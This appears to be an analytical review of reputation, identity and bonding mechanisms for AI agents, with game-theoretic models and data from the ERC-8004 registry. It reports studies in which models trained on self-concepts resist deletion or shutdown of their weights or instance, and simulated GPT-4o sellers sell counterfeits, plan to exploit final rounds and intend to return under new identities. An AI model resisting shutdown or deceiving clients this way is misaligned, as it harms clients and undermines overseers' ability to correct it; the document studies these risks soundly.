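Companies keep their reputations even as they replace their staff, machines and managers. Hu and colleagues respond that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people with bodies, since shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. This explains why the people behind a company care about its name, and an agent's owner can care for the same reason, but it doesn't explain why a company's record remains informative after most of the staff have left. The record probably remains informative because companies usually change gradually and their owners have a reason to find good replacements. An agent's owner can replace everything in a minute, so clients can't count on gradual change, but an owner with future income at stake still has a reason to test the new version first.

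Hu and colleagues accept that people can hold operators accountable for today's services. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents and some run without an owner.

People change over time too, but Hu and colleagues say that agents change in a different way, because nobody can run parallel copies of a person, return them to an earlier state, or silently replace them with someone else. Silent replacement is a serious problem for a record, but copying and resetting can also make a record more useful. If an update goes badly, the owner can restore the version that earned the ratings.

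Another objection is that models may one day keep learning while in use, so an agent could learn from losing clients. Hu and colleagues answer that such learning would make the agent's behaviour less stable, and that the agent would still be easy to copy and have replaceable parts. Learning would make behaviour less stable, but screening doesn't require perfect stability. Hu and colleagues themselves say that past performance can predict future performance if behaviour drifts only within limits. Clients can handle slow drift by giving recent ratings more weight, as Cairn does. Sudden changes are harder to handle because they may make every earlier rating outdated at once.

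Hu and colleagues argue that alignment is a trained property of a specific configuration, in reply to people who expect the problem to shrink as models become safer and more stable. If so, a configuration's track record is evidence of how well aligned it is, at least in the situations it has faced. They themselves propose tying an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation after any change, which would make little sense if a track record had no value even while the configuration stayed the same.

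Their case is therefore strong against scores that survive every update, but it does not show that a record is useless for screening between updates. On discipline, they rely heavily on the claim that models do not respond to sanctions, which is a question for experiments, and they give little weight to owners who do respond.

### What the identity experiments measured

The main experimental evidence that Hu and colleagues offer for unstable identity is a score of 0.0 from Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*. Perrier and Bennett had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generate profiles for agents, such as one called "EcoUrban Architect", and then play the roles. They ran five experiments, typically with 30 to 50 trials per condition, and scored five abilities from 0 to 1:

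- identifiability, whether the agent gives its name and role as the profile defines them
- continuity, whether it remembers facts from earlier in the session
- consistency, whether it answers reworded questions in the same way
- persistence, whether it describes itself and its goals similarly in a later session
- recovery, whether it returns to its original state after a misleading prompt and a correction

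Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments, but consistency was 1 in four and persistence was 1 in three. Perrier and Bennett write that the zeros do not mean a total lack of identity, and suggest a less strict test of whether an answer matches the profile. Agents with suitable tools sometimes planned well despite low identifiability.

This test matters less for a reputation system than it might seem, because clients recognise agent 22 by its cryptographic key and don't need to ask its name. Drift in the behaviour they are paying for is a bigger concern. In one experiment, an agent's role, version and confidence threshold had drifted far from its profile by the sixth turn, while its main directive and catchphrase stayed fairly stable. An agent can evidently keep some traits while losing others, so a client can't learn much from a single identity score.

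Later work supports this caution about self-descriptions. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents 16 invented profiles and collected 1,536 responses from three configurations. When asked directly for the identifier of their direct parent, the version they descended from, the agents gave it in all 48 answers. When the prompt asked for a self-portrait but not for that identifier, they included it in only 1 of 48. In a follow-up with eight profiles, naming the required fields raised the number of answers with all three identifiers from none to seven. Zhao and Zhao took only one sample per condition, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the wording of the question can cause low scores.

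An agent can also describe itself well and still not act as it described. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) distinguish between an agent that talks like a stable self and one that is organised like one. They propose using logs of the agent's steps to measure whether the parts of its identity are all present when it makes a decision or only appear separately during its work. For instance, the invoice agent might correctly state its payment limit at nine o'clock but no longer have that limit in its input when it approves a payment at ten.

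Other experiments vary what a model takes itself to be. Hu and colleagues report that *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the boundary of an AI's identity altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. The boundary could be drawn around the instance, the weights, the character or the whole system. The paper also found that models' descriptions of themselves depended on what the interviewer expected. Douglas and colleagues want developers to help AI systems form coherent and cooperative views of themselves. Hu and colleagues object that even a coherent persona is not a self.

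In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained such boundaries into five models whose weights anyone can download. For each boundary, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues that state what "I" refers to and when it ends. One version of a model learned that it is its weights, and others learned that they are a running instance, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then gave the models choices, such as whether to approve the deletion of every copy of their weights, and sampled 64 answers for most scenarios.

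The models became more protective of whatever they were trained to identify with. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did, and those trained to identify with the running instance rejected its termination 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell or stayed about the same.

Training also changed how the models regarded copies. Before training, they described an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After training, the figure was 70% for models that identified with their weights, 83% for those that identified with their preferences, and zero for those that identified with the instance. The models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of answers if an identical deployment took over the work, and in 18% if an unrelated system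 did.

The choices were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho did not test whether models protect a reputation. Still, the results are relevant to the 50 copies of agent 22. If one copy's misconduct hurts the record of all, a model that regards the other copies as itself might take their losses into account, while one that identifies with a single running process might not. Developers might therefore be able to influence which losses a model tries to avoid. But a model that protects its weights or its record may also resist correction, so it is unclear whether they should.

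### Which changes should reset a record?

Configuration binding uses cryptography to link an agent's identifier to its configuration, so that others can detect a change. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The owner of agent 22 could publish a hash of the agent's model, and clients could start a fresh record when the hash changes.

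But a published hash does not prove that the agent is running that file. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers properly, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. If the hash is only an entry in the agent's identity document, which an outside issuer vouches for, the swap goes undetected. An attacker who compromises the issuer can also have the new model approved.

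Ramil and colleagues therefore add a behavioural fingerprint to their framework, alongside cryptographic keys and a signed link to a responsible person. Their system compares the agent's measured performance over time with the performance expected of the declared model. This check can catch a swap even after the issuer has failed, but a substitute that behaves normally on everything the system measures would pass. Hu and colleagues expect an arms race here and favour cryptographic proofs that a given configuration ran, without revealing its details. Many owners rent their models from a provider that may update them without notice. These owners have no model file to hash, so the provider would have to supply the proof.

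Even with perfect proof of what ran, someone has to decide which changes to an agent should reset its reputation. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it open. If the record is bound to every byte of the agent, agent 22 loses its record each time it saves a note about a supplier, and it can never collect a second rating. If the binding leaves out memory, an attacker can plant notes that change the agent's conduct without affecting its record.

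The size of a change to an agent is a poor guide to whether its reputation should still apply. One new sentence in the instructions could make the agent approve everything from a certain supplier, while moving the whole system to another data centre might change nothing that matters to clients. Perrier and Bennett define an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a set tolerance over a chosen period. For reputation, this suggests checking whether the qualities that clients rated have changed. The owner of agent 22 could rerun 300 past jobs with known answers after each update and publish the results. An employer can't compare a new accountant with the old one this way, because the two can never be given exactly the same day's work under the same conditions.

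This works well for ordinary accuracy, but it will miss a rule about one supplier if none of the 300 jobs involves that supplier. A sensible policy would therefore depend on what changed. Routine notes could leave the record unchanged, while a bulk edit of the memory would require a new test. A new model would also require a test, and old ratings would count for much less. New instructions would need inspection, since tests can miss a narrow rule. If the agent gains permission to make larger payments, the old ratings are still evidence of how it handles small ones, but offer little evidence about large ones. After a sale, clients should see the earlier ratings and the date the owner changed.

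Frequent resets also weaken discipline. Suppose each period is a week, with a 25% chance of an update that erases the record and the rent that comes with it. The effective discount factor in the earlier example then falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. With a rent of 10, the continuation value drops from 190 to about 25. A stricter reset rule makes the record more accurate but gives the owner less to lose by cheating. It may also lead owners to delay security fixes to avoid losing a good record.

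Worse, an owner with a bad record could trigger a reset on purpose by editing one line of the instructions. To prevent this, a registry could let good ratings expire when the configuration that earned them changes, but keep reports of misconduct attached to the owner. An owner who really has fixed a fault would then have to earn back trust with new work, so honest repairs would take longer to improve the owner's reputation.

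### Many agents on a few models

Agents with different names and owners may still share a model, and are then likely to share some of its weaknesses. Most of the agents covered by the 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), which Hu and colleagues cite, rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The index counts products and does not measure how often they fail together, so the strength of this effect is uncertain.

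Sharing a model could make a large difference to a client who uses several agents to check each other. Suppose each of three well-rated agents misses 5% of forged invoices. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same forgery about once in 8,000 cases. If a weakness in the shared model makes them miss exactly the same forgeries, all three fail once in 20. Each agent's rating would be the same in both cases, so the client would need to know which model each agent runs and compare their mistakes on the same invoices.

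When an agent fails because of a flaw in its model, clients have reason to trust every other agent on that model a little less, including those that have never failed. If the fault was in the owner's instructions, the other agents' reputations should not suffer. The two-part ID of Chan, Kolt and colleagues could keep these cases separate, with reports about the model going under the shared part and reports about one agent's set-up under its own part. A new agent would then start with some evidence from others on the same model, but its owner would still have to show that the rest of the system works.

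## Does a record keep an agent honest if it can start again under a new name?

Suppose clients catch agent 22 diverting a payment, and the next day its owner registers the same software as agent 57. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. Anyone who looks up agent 57 finds no ratings, just as they would for an honest beginner. The owner's loss therefore depends on how badly clients treat beginners.

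### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how badly a community has to treat newcomers to keep its members cooperating. In their model, members of a large population are paired at random each round. If both partners cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a share α of the players leaves without advance warning, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but players can take a new name for free.

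With permanent names, everyone keeps cooperating under a mild rule that players cheat only those who cheated in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round. When players can change names freely, the cheat returns as a newcomer and avoids that loss, because everyone cooperates with newcomers under the rule.

Players could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats. A new name wouldn't help a cheater then, because nobody would be left to exploit. But in a large population accidents always happen, such as a lost network connection that looks like quitting on purpose, and a single accident would end all cooperation.

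Making newcomers "pay their dues" is a custom that does survive mistakes. Established players cheat newcomers part of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway and count as established after one round. Anyone who changes names to escape a bad record is treated as a newcomer again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

The dues lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If 10% leave, the loss is about 5%, and if 25% leave, it is about 14%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes. An established name has to be worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating, or players would cheat and switch names. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer something from newcomers to established players, because the established players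 then receive part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient. By the same logic, a new agent that works at a discount wastes less than one left idle, because clients keep the discount.

People also adopt such customs without any theory. Friedman and Resnick cite a study of online trading in Magic game cards, where the trader without a reputation had to mail their card first. The harm from suspicion isn't only financial. An online support group for parents of premature babies began to verify its members after someone who claimed to be 15 had deceived it for months, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

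The loss in the model is small partly because cheating earns a player only as much as one round of cooperation. Dues have to match the gain from cheating, so they must be much higher where one theft can bring in as much as years of honest work.

### What a second chance does to the deterrent

The earlier condition for honesty assumed that an actor who is caught never earns a rent again. Suppose instead that a fresh identity costs k and earns nothing for n periods, after which the actor is back to its full rent r. Honesty then pays when

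g ≤ p · [k + d · r · (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)]

With r = 10, d = 0.95 and a probation of five periods, the bracket is about 43 + k, compared with 190 for an actor that could not return. If checks catch only one false invoice in twenty, the deterrent is about 2 + k/20, compared with 9.5 for an actor that could not return.

Clients could lengthen the probation, but even fourteen periods without income would restore only about half of the original deterrent of 190. A whitewasher who can fake good ratings would also get through probation sooner. Adding a registration fee of 147 to the five-period probation would restore the full deterrent, but honest newcomers would have to pay the fee too, because nobody can tell them from whitewashers.

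A fee is less wasteful than idle time because somebody receives the money. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a given sum matters more to some people than to others. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to the rich players than to the poor ones, so any fee that deters the rich keeps the poor out. In an agent market, a fee large enough to deter a large company from theft would exclude a student with one useful agent.

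Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a certified pseudonym that each person can get only once in each area of activity, such as an auction site. An intermediary checks the person's real identity, then certifies the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. Other users can then rely on the holder having only one such name there, but nobody else, including the intermediary, knows whose it is. Anyone who declines to use one gives others a reason for distrust.

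A once-only name would have to belong to a person or company, because an owner can create any number of AI agents. The holder could still get more names by borrowing other people's identities. Somebody also has to decide how wide an area of activity each name covers. A wider area makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities the holder may want to keep separate.

### How a better record can raise the temptation

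The calculation so far treats the rent and the gain from misconduct as fixed. Gatta and colleagues let both depend on the agent's record.

In the model, two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's record. The reputation level F measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much evidence, mostly recent, supports them. Together they determine the volume v, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in one period. In the numerical examples, v = √(F · M). An agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.9) but little history (M = 0.1) handles a volume of 0.3. With the same ratings and a long history (M = 0.9), it handles 0.9.

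In each period, the agent's controller (whoever decides what it does) chooses whether to continue honestly or abscond, given the agent's current record. If the agent continues, it earns a fee f per unit of volume. The controller also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves later ratings. If the agent absconds, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a restart cost k, and begins again under a new name with a small volume v₀.

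The comparison is simplest when ratings change so slowly that an honest agent's record stays practically constant. Spending on quality then brings no return, so the controller spends nothing on it. An agent that stays honest forever is worth

f · v/(1 − d)

and one that absconds now and works honestly under its new name is worth

θ · v − k + d · f · v₀/(1 − d)

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, k = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01. With these values, a second theft right after the restart would bring in 0.007 and cost 0.05, so the restarted agent stays honest. The table gives the value of each choice at three volumes when there is no bond.

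| Volume entrusted | Honest, d = 0.90 | Abscond, d = 0.90 | Honest, d = 0.95 | Abscond, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, each unit of volume is worth 0.6 in present and future fees if the agent stays honest, and 0.7 if it steals. Because the proceeds must also cover the cost of restarting, theft is profitable only once volume passes about 0.45. An agent with a reputation level of 0.9 reaches that volume when its maturity is only 0.22. At a discount factor of 0.95, each unit of volume is worth 1.2 in fees, so the agent never steals, and a better record increases the advantage of staying honest.

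In this limit, a better record makes absconding more tempting when θ > f/(1 − d), because it adds more to the sum that the agent could steal than to the income at risk. When θ is smaller, a better record makes absconding less tempting. With θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, absconding becomes more tempting if the discount factor is below about 0.91 and less tempting if it is above that. The restart cost doesn't affect the direction. It is a fixed sum, like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, so it deters small agents much more than large ones.

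Small adjustments have large effects near the point where the direction changes. At 0.90, raising the fee from 6% to 6.6% of volume would keep the agent honest even at the highest volume. A spending limit that lowered the share it could steal from 70% to 64% would do the same. Clients could also keep the amount they entrust to any one agent below 0.45, however good its ratings are.

Whitewashers fare badly in the slow-update limit, since a restarted agent stays at a volume of 0.01 forever. If records change faster, a whitewasher recovers sooner, but an honest agent also gains more from good work. Gatta and colleagues tested the effect of update speed by solving the full model numerically at a discount factor of 0.90. When the record moved a thousandth of the way towards its new value each period, the boundary between honesty and absconding almost matched the simple formula. When it moved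 a tenth or a fifth of the way, the match was worse, and a better record no longer raised the temptation everywhere.

The model also assumes that an agent always loses its record when it steals. That is reasonable when an agent vanishes with clients' money, but much less so when it adds a small overcharge to every invoice. If half of all thefts went unnoticed and left the record intact, then by the same arithmetic even the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would steal once its volume passed about 0.28.

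An agent caught stealing might also keep its old name. Suppose its rating is a running average in which the latest period counts for a tenth. One theft would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.81 and leave the agent's maturity intact, so an agent with a long history would lose only about 5% of its volume. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a thief to start over generally deters more than letting it keep its name with a lower score. Registries therefore need to count reports of theft separately, because averaging a theft with hundreds of good ratings can deter less than making the thief start over, even when new names are free.

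### What a bond adds

A bond is money that the agent's side deposits in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven. In the model, the bond is a share b of the volume, so an agent that handles more has to deposit more, which avoids the problem with flat fees. The bond lowers what a thief can keep per unit of volume from θ to θ − b. It also lowers honest income from f to f − a·b, where a is what the owner gives up each period by locking away one unit of money.

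For the same agent, with a discount factor of 0.90 and a = 0.03, each percentage point of bond reduces the proceeds of theft by one point and the value of staying honest by 0.3 points. A bond of 5% raises the volume at which the agent absconds from about 0.45 to 0.69, and a bond of about 8% keeps it honest at every volume. If clients entrust an invoice agent with €100,000 a week at full volume, an 8% bond is €8,000.

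The bond can be so small because most of the deterrent is the future income a controller would lose by damaging the record. A controller who ignored all future income would have to post a bond of about 61% to make theft unprofitable. A record and a bond together may therefore be affordable where a bond alone would not be.

A bond can also weaken the incentive to be honest. The cost of locked money accumulates over the agent's whole future, so it matters most to patient owners. If a is larger than 1 − d, a higher bond reduces the value of honest work more than the value of theft at high volumes. Under the assumptions of Gatta and colleagues, this never makes an honest agent steal, because owners that patient already had good reason to stay honest at high volumes. They leave open what happens if the bond costs more than the fee brings in. Paying interest on the deposit, or accepting assets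 with few other uses, would reduce the problem.

Even a bond that prevents all theft may lower the quality of the work. Good work attracts more volume, but with a bond each unit of volume earns less, so the owner has less reason to pay for a better model or more careful checks. The owner of an always-honest agent never spends more on quality when the bond rises, and may spend less. With an 8% bond the effect is probably slight, since the fee falls only from 0.06 to 0.0576. With a 61% bond it falls to about 0.042. Also, an agent in the model loses its bond only for absconding, not for careless work.

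Somebody has to judge whether misconduct occurred before anyone forfeits a bond. Friedman and Resnick say the advantage of plain entry fees is that they need no such authority. The judgement also has to be accurate, because an owner who expects to escape the penalty half the time will treat the bond as if it were half as large.

A simulation suggests that language models respond to deposits they can lose, though the size of the effect is unclear. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played every buyer and seller in an online shop. A seller earned 4 on a good product and 6 on a bad one that it advertised as good. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1 and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller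 that puts down a deposit therefore earns more on average by being honest if buyers challenge more than one in four false claims.

The deposit option reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Each version ran only five times, and results varied widely between runs. In a further experiment, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and introduced news of financial trouble. Markets with ratings alone then had 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, fewer than the earlier market with deposits but no messages. During a price war, deposits made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 without them. The messages seem to have mattered at least as much as the deposits, which makes it hard to predict how deposits would affect other markets.

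### How long is an agent's future?

In the worked example, the agent steals if its discount factor is 0.90 and stays honest if it is 0.95, so its honesty depends heavily on what determines that factor.

How often clients arrive affects whether an agent stays honest, because the next job counts for more when jobs are more frequent. Suppose an owner values income a year from now at half of today's, mainly because something better may have replaced the agent by then. The discount factor per job is about 0.94 with one job a month and about 0.84 with one job a quarter. If the jobs are equally large, the agent with monthly jobs stays honest at every volume, while the agent with quarterly jobs has a price at which it absconds.

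The chance of replacement matters just as much. A risk of about 5% per period that the agent is shut down for unrelated reasons lowers a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.90. If a period is a week, the agent lasts about 19 weeks on average. Agents whose owners replace them several times a year may therefore have too short a future for their records to restrain them, unless the successor inherits the record and the clients.

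The future that matters is that of whoever makes the decision. When a provider withdraws the model behind agent 22, the owner can install another and keep the name. For the owner, this is a change of supplier, even if clients discount the old ratings. A model that cared only about its own continued work would have none after the withdrawal, even though the name remained in use.

A known closing date weakens the incentive to stay honest more than an uncertain one does. Suppose the owner of the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 plans to shut it down in ten weeks and leave the market. In the final week, honest work earns 0.06 per unit of volume and theft earns 0.7. No later income is at stake and the owner has no restart to pay for, so the agent now absconds, although it never did when it had no fixed end date.

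The agent would not abscond earlier if clients suspected nothing. Waiting a week brings a fee of 0.06 now and 0.7 from absconding later, which together are worth 0.725 today, more than the 0.7 from absconding at once. At a discount factor of 0.90, waiting is worth only 0.69, so the owner takes the money immediately.

If clients know the date and expect the theft, they can reason backward as in the chain-store example and will entrust nothing in any week. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short proof of the same result for a game in which players can help each other by lowering their own payoffs.

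People do not follow this logic completely. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's figures showing that negative feedback rises 44% before sellers leave eBay, which is far from universal fraud. In repeated games with a known end, people still cooperate in roughly 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Language models vary more in how they act in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different providers over 7,668 ten-round sequences. Some models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating entirely in the last round, while other models mostly kept cooperating when nobody could punish them any more. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent stopped cooperating more gradually. It moved from its cooperative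 choice of 3.75 to 4.5 in round nine, then to 5.25, the most profitable reply, in the final round.

Hiding when the game will end seems to prevent this. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that knew which round they were in, but not which would be the last, cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through all 15 rounds.

None of this amounts to reasoning back from the end to the beginning, which *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested directly. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but none of the models tested worked backwards round by round. More capable models may be able to. On present evidence, an announced shutdown probably endangers the last few jobs more than the whole remaining period. However, these games involve tokens and points, and agents might behave differently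 with larger sums at stake.

Lei and colleagues also asked their simulated sellers about their intentions before each move. In the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the final round. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Asking sellers about leaving may suggest the idea to them, so these figures are better evidence that the model can think of such strategies than that it would use them unprompted.

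An owner who wants clients to trust an agent until its last day can leave a bond in place until they have checked the final job. The bond has to be large because the agent has no future income to lose by cheating. With the values above, it must be about 66% of the volume, compared with 8% for an agent with no set closing date. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator approves the work, but an agent with access to the client's bank account can steal far more than its fee. Reducing the agent's permissions as the closing date approaches may protect clients better.

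### Which results need a payoff-maximising controller?

The thresholds above, the unravelling before a known end and the decline in quality under a bond all rest on the assumption that a controller compares two sums and takes the larger. Gatta and colleagues also assume that nobody can hold an identifiable person responsible. An owner who would face prosecution, or lose a larger business, has far more to lose than a restart cost of 0.05, and some owners would not steal in any case.

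Gatta and colleagues treat the agent and its controller as one decision-maker, but the owner decides whether to register a new name, while the model decides what to do with a particular invoice. The assumption fits the owner, who keeps the money, better than the model, because some models cooperate in a final round even when cheating would earn more. An honest model would not prevent whitewashing, though, because the owner can replace it with a less scrupulous one before the last job.

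The calculation also doesn't cover someone who steals the agent's access key. The record and the bond belong to the owner, so the thief loses neither, and neither deters the thief at any volume. The bond could still compensate clients, and it gives the owner a reason to guard the key.

Other conclusions hold whatever the controller wants. Clients entrust more to an agent with a better record, so they lose more if it fails, whether through theft, a hijacking or an honest mistake. Clients also can't tell from an empty record whether an agent is a beginner or a returning thief.

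Friedman and Resnick's case for dues assumes players who would cheat and switch names if they gained by it. If only one owner in fifty were like that, clients might prefer to trust every newcomer and accept the losses. But when names are free, one dishonest owner can register many. If 49 honest owners each register one agent in a year and the fiftieth registers a new one every week, the dishonest owner holds 52 of the 101 new names.

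## What do existing agent records reveal, and what can no record reveal?

ERC-8004, the standard under which agent 22 collects its ratings, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Enough people have used it since to show who registers agents and who rates them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch until 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

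Unlike the 2025 draft, the live version lets anyone rate an agent without its authorisation. The only exception is that owners and the managers they appoint can't rate their own agents. The score can be almost any number. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three chains, so the public record consisted only of ratings.

### Names without agents

Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base have a valid description file that declares at least one service. The share with a working service may be even lower, because a declared service might not respond when a client calls it. On Ethereum 53% of registered agents have no link to a description file, and on Base 37% have none. A single template text describes 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

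Some of this is harmless, since owners may reserve a name before they build the agent, and some platforms register names in bulk for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had registered. But the registry records a reserved name and a working agent the same way, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many working agents exist.

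The totals have grown quickly since May. The current version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that runs to 1 September 2026, reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses submitted 29,626 of the ratings, and on Gnosis, a smaller chain, all the ratings came from a single address.

Shen and colleagues also found two patterns of mass registration. On BNB Smart Chain, each address registered 1.2 agents on average, which fits people opening many wallets to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered about 33 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would stop the Avalanche pattern but miss the one on BNB Smart Chain. Checking that each owner is a real person would hinder the BNB Smart Chain pattern, but it would stop the Avalanche one only if it also limited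 how many agents each person can register.

### Four tests for a score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a client can rely on it, and found that the registry's scores meet none of them.

The first is that the ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets raters attach any label to any number, so that developers can record whatever matters to them. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 are revenue figures. Ratings labeled "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, apparently because some people rate out of 5 and others out of 100. An average of such numbers is meaningless, even when they all have the same label.

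The second condition is that a few hostile ratings can't move the score at will. The registry's own summary function returns a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating of

(n + 1) · t − n · m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

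Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would prevent that, but anyone could still add several ratings of 100. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t would take n · (t − m)/(100 − t) such ratings. For example, an agent with 20 ratings that average 85 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more. Using the median rating instead of the average would make an agent's score much harder to move, since an attacker would need about half of all ratings to control it.

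Third, each rating should reflect a real interaction. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers may not bother to attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments directly. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that agents usually accept, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Even this overstates the number of real clients, because it counts reviewers who had paid anyone, not just the agent they rated.

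The last condition is that manipulating a score costs more than the manipulator can gain. A rating costs about 5.5 US cents in fees on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, about 259 times the fee for a rating. That income is only a rough measure of what a cheat could gain, and the sums are tiny. The researchers did not examine whether anyone has lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

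### Reviewers with the same source of money

To estimate how many ratings are fake, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. Every new wallet has a first funder because somebody has to send it some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. They treated reviewers whose chains led back to the same wallet as suspected members of one coordinated group. The table shows what remains without those reviewers.

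| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers under suspicion | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three chains, about 82% of rated agents lose their entire record. The share is much lower on Ethereum, but agents there average only two ratings each.

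Wallets with the same first funder do not necessarily have the same owner. A service that pays thousands of customers may be the first to fund many strangers' wallets, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the behaviour of the largest groups is hard to explain as the work of independent clients. On Base, one party funded 80 wallets that were each used to give a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets had no later activity. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain.

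The purpose of the suspect ratings seems to vary. On Ethereum, they mostly inflate scores. Removing them lowers the median score by 15.9 points among agents that declare a service and also have other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them typically raises the score. On Base, 98.5% of the rated agents without a description file have suspect ratings, which looks like the work of software going through a list. The effect on clients is similar in each case, because they see a score that no customer's experience supports.

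An agent's rating on one blockchain also doesn't predict its rating on another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were unrelated.

### Why no neutral formula can exclude fake raters

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* that a large class of reputation formulas can't automatically discount fake ratings.

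A community can be modeled as a network in which each member is a point and each rating is a weighted link. A formula uses the network to give every member a score. The formula is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and no member has a special position, as with an average or a ranking by the number of good ratings. An attacker can add any number of identities and any links among them, but can't create ratings from honest members. Under these conditions, every symmetric formula is open to Sybil attacks, except for trivial formulas such as one that gives everybody the same score.

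An attacker can copy the whole honest community, creating a false member for every real one and a false rating for every real rating. A symmetric formula can't distinguish the copy from the original, so each false member scores exactly as high as the real member it copies. The attacker then owns an identity that nobody in the community outranks. More honest ratings don't help, since the attacker can copy those too.

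The proof assumes that identities are free, that the formula uses only the ratings, and that it favours nobody in advance. Cheng and Friedman show that scores can resist the attack if they start from one fixed member and pass trust along chains of links, provided that lengthening a chain or splitting it in two never increases trust. These scores depend on the starting member, so two clients may see different scores for the same agent. Each remedy proposed for agent registries gives up at least one of the three assumptions.

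### Ratings that only paying clients can leave

Requiring a payment makes false links cost money. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. The optional proof of payment in ERC-8004 doesn't meet this standard because nobody checks what raters submit. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claim such proof come from suspect reviewers, the same share as among ratings without it.

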